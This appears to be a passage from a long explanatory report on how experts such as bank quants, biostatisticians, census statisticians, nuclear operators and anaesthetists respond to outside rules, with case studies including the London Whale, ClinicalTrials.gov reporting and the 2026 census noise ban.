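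Quants can legitimately calculate value at risk in several ways. For example, they can choose how many years of past prices to use or how to simulate future ones. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that these choices systematically change the reported risk, and that banks with little capital tend to choose the less conservative methods. Each choice may be defensible on its own, so a supervisor who objects has to argue about statistics with specialists.

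The existing penalties appear to be too weak, and stronger ones might help. Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, followed 17 banks from 2002 to 2019 and recorded when they revised their models. Banks that had underreported risk more were less likely to report switching to a model that would require more capital. American regulators changed the trading rules in 2013 to capture risk better, but American banks then reported 35% less risk and underreported it 50% more. Sizova argues that regulators set the penalties as if banks were more cautious than they are, and that better supervision could partly make up for the weak penalties.

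### The London Whale

In January 2012 a change of model hid a problem at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank. Its chief investment office, which invested the bank's spare cash, had built an enormous position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Bruno Iksil managed the trades from London, and other traders nicknamed him the London Whale.

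According to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, a teaching case on the episode, the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit on four consecutive days that month. On 30 January it changed to a new model, which appeared to halve its value-at-risk. The bank later discovered that it had not implemented the model properly and went back to the old one. By then the position had grown much harder to sell, and the bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

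The new model contained a mistake that seems to have been accidental. According to Treasury & Risk (2013), JPMorgan's own report attributed part of the loss to a spreadsheet formula that lowered the value at risk. The modeller had meant to divide by the average of two numbers, but the formula divided by their sum, so prices looked about half as volatile as they were.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) found that analysts had judged the old model too conservative, and that the office hurriedly adopted the new one while it was over its limit. Traders, risk staff and quants often attacked risk measures that made the portfolio look dangerous. Managers mostly ignored breaches of the limits or ended them by raising the limits. *JP Morgan manipulated VAR and CRM models at London whale unit*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, links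 the model changes to efforts to reduce the capital required for the trades.

The analysts may have sincerely believed that the old model exaggerated the danger. But people rarely search hard for errors in a result they hoped for. If the faulty formula had doubled the value at risk, the traders would probably have found the mistake within days.

### Chief risk officers

JPMorgan had both a chief risk officer and a board risk committee when it made these trades, as Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out. Many American banks had created the chief risk officer post about ten years earlier. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and banks responded to this and other new rules by promoting their risk experts to senior management.

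In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, the sociologists Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010. A University of Toronto summary of the study reports that banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest derivatives, but no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and simpler. The riskiest derivatives were swaps, credit derivatives and options sold over the counter, meaning directly between two parties instead of on an exchange. American law had left this market largely unregulated.

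The sociologists propose two mechanisms. The first is how risk managers saw their job. They had gained influence during the financial troubles of the 1980s but lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when few executives worried about disaster. They then began to present themselves as people who could raise profits by seeking the highest return for each unit of risk, and the new derivatives suited this aim. The second is "organizational licensing," in which the managers of trading desks felt less need to watch their own risk once a senior executive was responsible for it.

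Compliance staff usually behave differently. UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), a notice for a talk by Dobbin, explains that they usually expand their own role by exaggerating the danger of government penalties, so their employers do more than the law requires. Chief risk officers advertised their ability to satisfy the law but had a different agenda. Edelman's work on employment law would lead us to expect their office to become a symbol of compliance, and in this case the symbol may have done harm.

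The study does not prove that appointing a chief risk officer led banks to trade more derivatives. A bank that already planned to expand its derivatives business might have appointed one to manage the expansion, so the plan would have caused both the appointment and the trades. Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis without getting into nearly as much trouble, which Pernell calls a puzzle.

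The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allows a better test of cause and effect, because it forced some banks to create the post. It required banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer, and those with at least $10 billion to have a board risk committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to change with large banks that already had these arrangements, in a sample of 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It also compared banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. Risk fell across the industry after the law passed, but the committees and officers did not cause the fall. The first comparison gave weak evidence that chief risk officers increased risk, and the second showed no effect.

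Pernell and her colleagues counted derivatives, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured how much the banks' share prices moved during a period when banks faced many other new rules. Together, the two studies suggest that creating the post did little to make banks safer. Giving risk managers real authority might work better. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite Ellul and Yerramilli's earlier finding that banks with strong and independent risk management took less risk.

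### The quants' own reforms

Some experts objected to model-based rules before Basel II existed. In 2001 a group including Paul Embrechts, a mathematician who studies extreme events, and Charles Goodhart, the economist behind Goodhart's law, sent the Basel Committee a critical response to its plans. They warned that the usual statistical models underestimated how likely large losses were to happen together. They also argued that markets become more dangerous when many banks follow similar models, because they all try to sell at once. The crisis bore out the first warning, as the jump in exceptions from 2007 to 2009 shows, and was at least consistent with the second.

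Two well-known quants tried to reform their profession in January 2009. Emanuel Derman had been a physicist before leading a quantitative research group at Goldman Sachs, and Paul Wilmott was a mathematician who trained quants. Their *Financial Modelers' Manifesto* defended models as useful simplifications but criticised colleagues who treated finance as if it were physics. It ended with an oath, based on the one doctors take, to remember that the world "doesn't satisfy my equations", to state a model's assumptions and omissions, and to give the people who used it no "false comfort" about its accuracy.

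The oath addressed a real problem, because the executives who rely on a model usually cannot judge it. But no organisation could expel a quant who broke it, and a quant who told a trading desk unwelcome things might lose a bonus. Unlike the biologists' statement at Asilomar, the manifesto never became an official rule. If it changed anyone's behaviour, it did so through conscience, so there are few records of its effect.

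### Quants who check other quants

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risk of relying on faulty models. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The agencies told banks to keep an inventory of their models, document them, and have people other than a model's developers test its theory and compare its predictions with events. They called this testing "effective challenge". The testers needed to understand the model, be independent of its developers, and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

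Banks hired many quants to do this work, and model validation became a career of its own. Validators are compliance staff, but unlike the university safety coordinators, they usually have the same training as the people they check. They still work for the bank, and their influence depended partly on bank examiners, who could criticise a bank for neglecting validation. A validator who wanted to delay a profitable model could warn the trading desk about the next examination.

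The guidance was nine months old when JPMorgan began using the faulty formula, and it did not prevent the London Whale losses. But one early failure at one bank is a poor measure of the guidance's effect, and the errors that validators caught before a model went into use rarely became public.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter document, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). It keeps the idea of effective challenge and most of the advice on testing, and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It states that it sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management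 of models.

Supporters of the change argue that examiners had been treating advice as binding rules. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes heavy spending on regular validation cycles, documentation and new departments. Industry feedback indicated that examiners were applying the guidance more rigidly than its drafters had intended, especially at small community banks. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the agency had to explain in 2025 that community banks did not need to validate their models every year. A small bank with a few simple credit-scoring models does not need the same controls as JPMorgan, and validators who spend their time on forms have less time to look for errors.

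The legal change is also smaller than it sounds, because the agencies' regulations, which SR 26-2 cites, have said since 2021 that examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. But examiners evidently kept treating SR 11-7 almost as a requirement, since banks would otherwise have had little reason to complain about it.

Critics of the change can point to research on bank models showing that quants and their employers have skewed estimates where outsiders were unlikely to notice. Independent validators are among the few people who can notice, and under the new text they can no longer easily threaten a trading desk with an examiner's report. Supervisors can still punish unsafe practices, but they may struggle to prove that a practice is unsafe until the bank has lost money. The agencies cited supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling as their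 reasons for the change. They did not estimate how many model failures SR 11-7 had prevented or how much unnecessary work it had caused.

The new text also defines a model more narrowly, leaving out simple arithmetic such as that "found within spreadsheets". JPMorgan's value-at-risk model would still count, even though part of it ran on a spreadsheet. But a bank that wanted less to validate would have some room to argue that some of its calculations are simple arithmetic rather than models.

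The most disputed omissions are generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. The agencies left both out because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to rely on their own risk management instead. This makes some sense, because a validator can compare a predicted default rate with actual defaults, but it is much harder to say what the right answer from a chatbot to a customer would be. Guidance written for credit models might have produced a lot of irrelevant paperwork. An opinion article in American Banker criticizes the omission for leaving bankers to sort out many of the difficult questions about AI themselves. The agencies promised to ask for public comments, but CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that this was still only a plan in July, and that countries are taking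 increasingly different approaches.

Banks' choices will now show how far they had internalized validation. If they believed it protected them from expensive mistakes, they will keep their validators and apply similar checks to AI. If they mainly wanted to satisfy examiners, their validation departments will shrink and their model inventories will go out of date. Eight months is too short to tell, and banks don't have to publish the figures that would settle the question.

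## How did statisticians and trial researchers respond to rules on data and reporting?

Biostatisticians, who plan medical studies and analyse the results, owe much of their authority to a 1962 US drug law, just as the people who validate banks' models owed much of theirs to bank supervisors. Most biostatisticians welcomed the law. Medical researchers were far slower to obey a 2007 law that required them to publish their trial results within a year. The US Census Bureau's duty to keep people's answers secret divided experts, and in June 2026 the government banned the Bureau's chosen method of protecting the answers.

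### Proof that a drug works

Until 1962 a company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Companies often relied on reports from doctors who thought their patients had improved on the drug. Many patients get better anyway, so statisticians preferred controlled trials, which compare people who receive the drug with similar people who do not. In a British trial published in 1948, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill used random numbers to decide which tuberculosis patients would get the antibiotic streptomycin, so that doctors could not steer the healthier ones towards it. Most other doctors and companies did not follow this example, and no rule required them to.

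Congress passed the 1962 drug amendments after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. The amendments required "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, from "adequate and well-controlled investigations".

Doctors and drug companies resisted. The American Medical Association had told Congress that only the profession's long experience with a drug could settle whether it worked, a claim about who should decide as well as about evidence. The law also applied to drugs approved since 1938, and the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to organise expert panels to review them. When the FDA tried to withdraw Panalba, a popular antibiotic combination that the reviewers had judged ineffective, its maker, Upjohn, went to court and cited doctors' experience. In 1970 the FDA issued regulations describing what a well-controlled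 trial had to include, and in 1973 the Supreme Court ruled for the agency in a group of related cases.

By 1984 the FDA had classified 1,051 of 3,443 reviewed products as not effective, often because there was no good evidence of a benefit rather than because anyone had shown the drug to be useless. Still, doctors had prescribed these products for years without noticing a problem, so their experience was a much weaker test than the Association had suggested.

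Some doctors also fought the statisticians. In 1970 a large randomised trial reported more deaths from heart disease among diabetics taking the drug tolbutamide than among those on a placebo. Many diabetes specialists rejected the result, criticised how the trial had assigned and analysed its patients, and sued to stop the FDA from requiring a warning. The agency did not finish the warning until 1984.

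A controlled trial can still mislead if the analyst decides what to report after seeing the data. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures 20 unrelated outcomes, and the analyst counts any result with *p* below 0.05 as a success. The chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Under later guidance, companies were therefore supposed to choose the main outcome and the analysis in advance. In 1998 regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan agreed on a guideline, E9, under which a company should settle its analysis plan before anyone learns which patients received the drug. E9 also makes a qualified statistician responsible for all the statistical work.

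The guideline thus reserved a job for statisticians. The FDA had its own statisticians, who reanalysed companies' data, so companies needed people who could answer their questions. A statistician who refused to let the marketing department switch to a more flattering outcome could now blame the regulator. The rule also limited statisticians' freedom, because a fixed plan stops them from trying other methods until one gives the desired answer, but most already considered that bad practice.

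It is hard to say how much the new authority mattered, because many statisticians had argued for randomised trials before the law offered them anything, and the FDA's power to refuse a drug would have forced companies to run the trials anyway. The law's critics had a stronger argument about its effect on the development of new drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs without making them better on average. Others blamed much of the decline on causes that predated the law.

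### Results due within a year

Even when researchers fix the analysis in advance, doctors may never see the results. By 2007 several companies had hidden trials that showed their drugs to be dangerous or ineffective. That year Congress required the party responsible for a trial, usually its sponsor, to post a summary of the results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within one year after researchers collect the last data on the main outcome. The law covers most trials of FDA-regulated products, apart from the earliest safety studies. Sponsors can get up to two more years if they are still seeking approval, or an extension for good cause, according to a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026).

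At first, few trials reported their results on time. Monique Anderson and colleagues examined 13,327 trials that ended between January 2008 and August 2012 and that the law probably covered. According to *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, a summary by the research partnership CTTI, 13.4% reported results within 12 months and 38.3% had reported by the time of the audit. According to *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov*, Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found in September 2019 that 1,722 of 4,209 trials (41%) had met the one-year deadline. *Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period* shows that the share of cancer trials with results within 24 months rose from 5.1% in or before 2007 to 39.1% in 2017.

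The latest figure comes from an internal FDA analysis (2026), which found that 29.6% of the trials very likely covered by the law and past their deadline had no posted results. About 70% had posted something, though not necessarily on time. Reporting has clearly improved, but the audits differ in which trials they count and how, so the exact size of the improvement is unclear. A regulation that took effect in 2017 and spelled out which trials the law covers probably contributed.

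Drug companies reported trial results on time more often than universities and the government did. In Anderson's audit, 17% of industry trials reported on time, against 8.1% of those funded by NIH and 5.7% of those with other academic or government funding, according to Duke Health, where Anderson worked. These rates don't credit sponsors who had a lawful reason for delay, but HealthDay's *Most Clinical Trial Results Not Reported on Time to Government* reports that only half of the NIH-funded trials and 45% of the academic ones had either complied or had such a reason. DeVito's audit also found that industry did better. Anderson found industry's lead encouraging, because worries about industry had led to the website's creation.

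### A fine that nobody pays

Banks could shade their risk estimates because supervisors had trouble detecting it, but anyone can look up a clinical trial and see that its results are missing. The difficulty is enforcement. The FDA can fine violators up to $14,724 a day, a maximum raised from $10,000 for inflation, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a survey of academic medical centres. *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that the agency's list of penalties showed no fines in the previous five years. TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting, states in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) that the FDA has never imposed one.

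Suppose posting a trial's results costs $5,000 in staff time. A fine of $10,000 a day for a year would total $3.65 million, so a purely self-interested sponsor would comply if the yearly chance of such a fine were above about 0.14%. With roughly 3,000 trials overdue, the FDA could reach that level by fining about four sponsors a year.

The FDA first sends the sponsor a pre-notice asking it to correct the problem, and a formal notice may follow. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, counted 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. After a formal notice, the sponsor has another 30 days before the agency considers a fine, so it can wait for that notice without being fined. The formal notices do seem to work. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, found that they had usually brought compliance, and the FDA's *Notices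 of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* lists response letters for six of the eight cases.

Most sponsors eventually post their results, although the deterrence calculation, taken literally, predicts that hardly any would. Drug companies have regulatory departments that deal with the FDA all year, so one more form is routine for them, but many universities had no such staff. In a 2018 survey, 43% of academic organisations had a policy on registering trials and 35% had one on reporting results. NIH can withhold grants, the threat that kept molecular biologists compliant in the 1970s, and it sent more than 300 letters after an audit in 2022. But NIH-funded trials had lagged behind industry's in both earlier audits, so the power to withhold money evidently did little while sponsors did not expect NIH to use it.

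The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". Wicks and Clissold, who are lawyers in the field, think deliberate concealment is much rarer than missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible. Lawyers who advise sponsors have an interest in blaming error rather than concealment, but the reporting gap between industry and universities supports their view, since universities have no share price to protect. TranspariMED adds that publishing a trial of a failed treatment does little for an academic's career. Most missing reports are therefore probably due to neglect, and it is hard to distinguish sponsors who hide bad results from those who forgot to report.

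### Do reminders and public trackers help?

*Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* describes the best evidence on reminders, a randomised trial from 2014. Maruani and colleagues emailed some of the investigators whose trials were complete but had no reported results. After six months, 24% of the trials in the emailed group had reported results, against 14% in the control group. The emails cost almost nothing, but three-quarters of the trials in the emailed group still had not reported.

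The FDA tried a similar approach on 30 March 2026, when it sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. It had never emailed sponsors on this scale. The agency normally has to study each trial's file to decide whether the law applies, which is slow, so this time it wrote to everyone whose trial seemed likely to qualify. The share of results that are missing is quite uncertain. TranspariMED notes that an independent tracker puts it at 21.5%, well below the FDA's figure, and Citeline, a company that tracks drug development, thinks some messages went to sponsors with valid reasons for delay. TranspariMED had suggested the approach and expects hundreds of new reports. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wanted the FDA to "just drop the hammer" and impose fines. The FDA has not published how many recipients responded. In October it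 sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

The evidence on public shaming is weaker. The Bennett Institute at Oxford runs *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website that names sponsors with overdue trials. UAEM used the site's data to write to 39 sponsors with poor records, and their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026 (*FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis*, 2026). UAEM mentions no comparison group, and some sponsors got worse. In Europe, universities quickly improved their reporting after a similar tracker appeared, but campaigners had also persuaded politicians to pressure them.

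European regulators now send automatic reminders before and after each reporting deadline. *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) cites the regulators' September 2026 performance report, which showed that fewer than 10% of due trials lacked results. But some of the documents that sponsors upload lack basic outcome data, and regulators do not appear to check for this, so a sponsor can look compliant while giving doctors very little information.

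Universities can also do much to improve compliance themselves. *Improving ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* (Patton, Basaca and Brown, 2018) describes a "dramatic turnaround" at Stanford within 17 months, after the medical school set up a central office and sent regular compliance reports to department chairs. Patton, Basaca and Brown worked at the school. Stanford also changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which mattered most.

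### Adding noise to the census

Trial researchers had to publish more, while census statisticians have to publish detailed statistics without revealing anyone's answers. Title 13, the federal law on the census, requires the Census Bureau to keep those answers confidential. Congress imposed this rule from outside the profession but let the Bureau choose the method. For the 2010 census, the Bureau swapped the records of some similar households between neighbourhoods before it made the tables.

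Computer scientists had shown that someone with enough statistical tables can reconstruct the individual records behind them. Researchers at the US Census Bureau tried this on the Bureau's own 2010 tables. They reconstructed a record for every resident, and 46% matched the confidential records exactly on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. After linking the reconstructed records to commercial databases, they correctly named about 52 million people, 17% of the population. The Bureau decided to protect the 2020 results with differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to the counts.

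Suppose a census block has one resident aged 85 or over. A computer adds a random number to the count. The number is 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on, halving at every step. The published count is then 1 with probability 1/3. If nobody that old lived there, it would still be 1 with probability 1/6. A reader who sees a 1 learns only a little, because a 1 is only twice as likely if the person exists. A reader who thought beforehand that there was an even chance the person existed would now put it at two in three. The same noise makes no practical difference to the count for a city with 20,000 such residents.

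Formally, a method M gives this protection at level ε if, for any two sets of records D and D′ that differ in one person and any result *r*,

Pr[M(D) = *r*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) = *r*]

In the example e^ε is 2, so ε is about 0.69. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. For the 2020 figures that states use to draw electoral districts, the Bureau chose a total ε of 19.61, spread over many tables. The worst-case limit is then a factor of roughly 330 million, which by itself guarantees almost no privacy, though a realistic attacker would learn much less than the limit allows.

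The Census Bureau's decision to use differential privacy was an outside rule for the demographers, planners and state officials who use census data. Steven Ruggles, a demographer at the University of Minnesota, argued that the law forbids revealing who gave an answer and that differential privacy went much further. He also thought the Bureau had exaggerated the threat to privacy. He and David Van Riper calculated that random guessing would have produced most of the matches in the Bureau's reconstruction experiment, which they compared to a clinical trial without a control group.

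The Bureau's researchers replied that guessing works for people who resemble their neighbours, but not for those who differ from them. In a later analysis, they counted 3.4 million people of a different race or ethnicity from most people around them, whose answers an attacker could infer with 95% accuracy, far better than by guessing. Ruggles was right that the first experiment needed a baseline, but a real risk remained after one was added. Neither side could identify an outsider who had carried out such an attack on the 2010 data.

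Data users had a more practical objection, and events mostly supported it. When the Bureau removed negative counts and made the totals add up, early test versions moved people on paper from large places to small ones. Some blocks had children but no adults. The Bureau published several rounds of test data, invited comments and raised ε substantially before it released the final figures. It kept state populations exact and advised people not to rely on counts for single blocks.

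In March 2021 Alabama sued to stop the method, arguing that the state had a right to accurate numbers for drawing its districts. Sixteen other states supported the suit. In June a panel of three federal judges refused to block the method, largely because Alabama could not show that figures not yet released would harm it. Alabama dropped the case in September, so no court decided whether the noise was lawful.

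### The 2026 ban

On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, overruled the Bureau's statisticians. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), makes accuracy the main aim and prohibits noise in all new statistical products from the Bureau and its sister agency for economic statistics. The agencies must protect confidentiality by publishing less detail (coarsening) or, as a last resort, by leaving numbers out (suppression). The order took effect at once and without public comment, according to *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) from Georgetown CCF, a university health policy centre.

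The table shows how each method would treat the hypothetical block with one resident aged 85 or over.

| Method | What the Bureau might publish | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (banned) | A count of 0, 1 or 2, and occasionally something further off | Each small number may be wrong |
| Coarsening (preferred) | "Aged 65 or over: 6" | Nobody can see how many are over 85 |
| Suppression (last resort) | A blank, plus at least one more blank | Readers lose a second number too, because otherwise they could subtract from the total |

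The ban reached well beyond differential privacy. The Bureau interprets it as also covering swapping, a method that some critics of the 2020 noise would have been content to keep. NC OSBM (2026), North Carolina's state budget office, points out that the Bureau had been developing noise methods since the 1970s so that it could publish more about small places.

There is a reasonable case for the order. Users can see a blank or a broad age range, but they cannot see which numbers the noise has changed. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says noise had raised concerns that the statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. The choice of ε was also never purely technical. In *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, an account of an August meeting between Bureau leaders and statisticians, Hart (2026) argues that the Bureau's staff had long presented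 a policy decision about how much risk to accept as a technical matter. Elected officials and the people they appoint have a good claim to make that decision.

Many statisticians accepted this but thought the Department had also made the technical decision. At least three speakers at the meeting told the Bureau's leaders that officials may put accuracy first but that experts should choose the method, according to *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026). Five organisations of researchers and data users, including the Population Association of America, the main professional society for demographers, asked the Department to withdraw the order or at least to publish a plan and consult people (APPAM, *Protecting Data Privacy and Research Integrity*). The American Statistical Association co-sponsored a webinar on the consequences.

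*Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), from APDU, an association of data users, predicts less privacy, less usable data, or both. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines similarly argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that removing a tool does not remove the trade-off between privacy and usable data. Early signs support their concerns about the data. In August the Bureau indefinitely delayed the 2025 figures from the American Community Survey, its large yearly household survey. Its leaders said that no product would end, but warned that the last redistricting file without noise dated from 1980 and had less detail on race and no count of people old enough to vote. Jarosz and colleagues report leaked documents that cite the order as a reason to drop questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation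 from the 2030 census. All three work with groups that depend on federal data, so they have a stake in the dispute.

The Bureau has obeyed so far, with some exceptions. Staff may still use noise in conference papers that carry a disclaimer, and one group of employment statistics will keep it until about a dozen states revise agreements that require it. The Bureau also still allows random rounding in some products, subject to review, although rounding affects small counts much as noise does. In mid-2027 the Bureau plans to release trial data for the 2030 census, which will let outsiders check how much detail and privacy are left.

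### Who gains authority from the rule

Experts are more likely to welcome a rule that expands their authority. Biostatisticians welcomed rules that required their services, as did bank risk officers after 2002. The noise added to 2020 census data gave privacy specialists a say over figures that demographers had long treated as theirs, and the 2026 order took a decision away from the Census Bureau's statisticians. The requirement to post trial results gave researchers more paperwork but no new authority. It also created jobs for administrators in offices like Stanford's, who then had their own reasons to press researchers to post.

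But this pattern explains support for rules better than compliance with them. The FDA can keep a drug off the market if its trials are poor, but it has never fined anyone for failing to report results, so this difference in enforcement could account for most of the difference in behaviour. People who gain authority from a rule also tend to have believed in it beforehand, as the statisticians did, so it is hard to tell whether they support it out of ambition or conviction.

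The demographers do not fit the pattern. Their association opposed a ban on noise, even though many of them had complained about the noise and keeping it would have left the privacy specialists in charge. Presumably most of them cared more about having detailed figures for small places than about who decided how to protect those figures.

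## What made doctors and nuclear operators adopt outside rules?

After accidents and lawsuits, nuclear operators and anaesthetists went further than most of the experts described so far by writing their own safety standards, teaching them to newcomers and putting pressure on colleagues who ignored them. Surgeons and the hospitals that train doctors reported near-perfect compliance with newer safety rules, but independent observers often found that it was lower.

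### Hostages of each other

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the reactor core melted, though little radiation escaped. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier. The operators there had realised what was wrong in time, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

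After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and called for changes at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* groups most of its advice under four themes: management involvement, normative systems, learning from experience and professionalism. That December the utilities opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American company with a nuclear plant joined.

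INPO's inspectors, many of them on loan from other utilities, spend about two weeks at each plant roughly every two years. They watch people work, look at maintenance and grade the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. Many of them have run reactors, so they can recognise sloppy work that a lay visitor would miss, which raises *p* in the earlier inequality. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, the chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst at a closed session once a year. A bad grade also costs money, because utilities insure their plants through a company they own together, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

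Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* that nuclear utilities accepted outside rules because, after Three Mile Island, they believed another serious accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against all of them. Suppose an improvement costs a utility $10 million and lowers its chance of a serious accident by one in a thousand. If the accident would cost that utility $5 billion, the improvement is worth only $5 million to it, and a purely self-interested company would not pay. But if the accident would also cost the other utilities $10 billion in closures and new rules, the improvement is worth another $10 million to them, so they have a good reason to press the company to make it. The utilities also had regional monopolies at the time, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. In the chemical industry, shared fear was not enough to bring about independent inspections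 at first, and its voluntary safety programme began without them.

Unlike INPO, the NRC could shut down a plant. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. INPO had privately criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. After the shutdown, INPO's president told the company that its recovery plans were inadequate, and the company's two top executives soon left. Peer pressure probably worked as well as it did because everybody knew the regulator might step in.

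American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced around 90% since the early 2000s. Over the same period, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year at a typical reactor to less than one. INPO's contribution is hard to separate from other causes because every utility belonged to it, leaving no comparison group, and the NRC was tightening its own rules at the same time. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from NEI, the industry's trade association, credits the utilities, the regulator and INPO together. In the American Nuclear Society's interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place gives the utilities' own teams "the bulk of the credit". Utilities also had a commercial reason to make much of the improvement, since they could earn more by keeping their reactors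 running.

### What the secret reports hide

INPO gives its inspection reports to the utility concerned and lets NRC staff read them, but keeps them from the public. An anti-nuclear group sued the NRC to obtain INPO documents and lost in 1992, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish such material. Supporters of secrecy argue that operators admit mistakes more freely when newspapers and lawyers will not see the report. This is plausible, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how often INPO gave a good grade to a badly run plant.

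The NRC's public ratings are not very informative, because most reactors get the same one. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that the NRC put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its highest category. INPO ranks companies, so one has to come last. However, those companies also govern INPO. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes a board of 12 chief executives and two presidents, all from member utilities. The NRC and INPO work closely together, and jointly prepared NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety. POGO, a watchdog group, once complained that the NRC had yet to verify 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators said they had made.

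In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of an American football into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO's visits nor the NRC's had uncovered the damage. The plant's owner had persuaded the NRC to let it postpone an inspection. It later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the agency about the lid's condition, and paid $28 million to settle the case. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, published after this discovery, calls Three Mile Island the industry's "first significant wake-up call". Operators had clearly adopted many of INPO's standards, but at least one company still put its production schedule first when it thought it could.

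### Anaesthetists and their insurers

American anaesthetists had a more immediate financial reason to change. In the early 1980s they made up about 3% of insured doctors but accounted for more than a tenth of malpractice payouts. In many of the worst cases, a breathing tube had come loose or gone into the patient's stomach, and nobody noticed until the brain had gone several minutes without oxygen. A 1982 television documentary publicised such deaths. Ellison Pierce, who became president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists soon afterwards, made safety his main cause and helped start a foundation for it.

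The insurer shared by Harvard's teaching hospitals was worried about the cost of anaesthesia claims. In 1985 a committee of Harvard anaesthetists wrote minimum standards for all nine hospitals. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout the operation, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and monitor breathing and circulation continuously. The national society adopted similar standards in October 1986 and soon also required pulse oximeters, finger clips that measure blood oxygen. Some insurers lowered premiums for anaesthetists who used the new monitors.

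The experts therefore wrote the standards themselves, while insurers and courts put pressure on them. Once the standards existed, a lawyer could use any departure from them against a doctor. Anaesthetists also had other reasons to comply, because the monitors warned them about the accident they feared most and took little effort to use. The laboratory scientists in the earlier study likewise followed rules most strictly when they recognised the hazards themselves.

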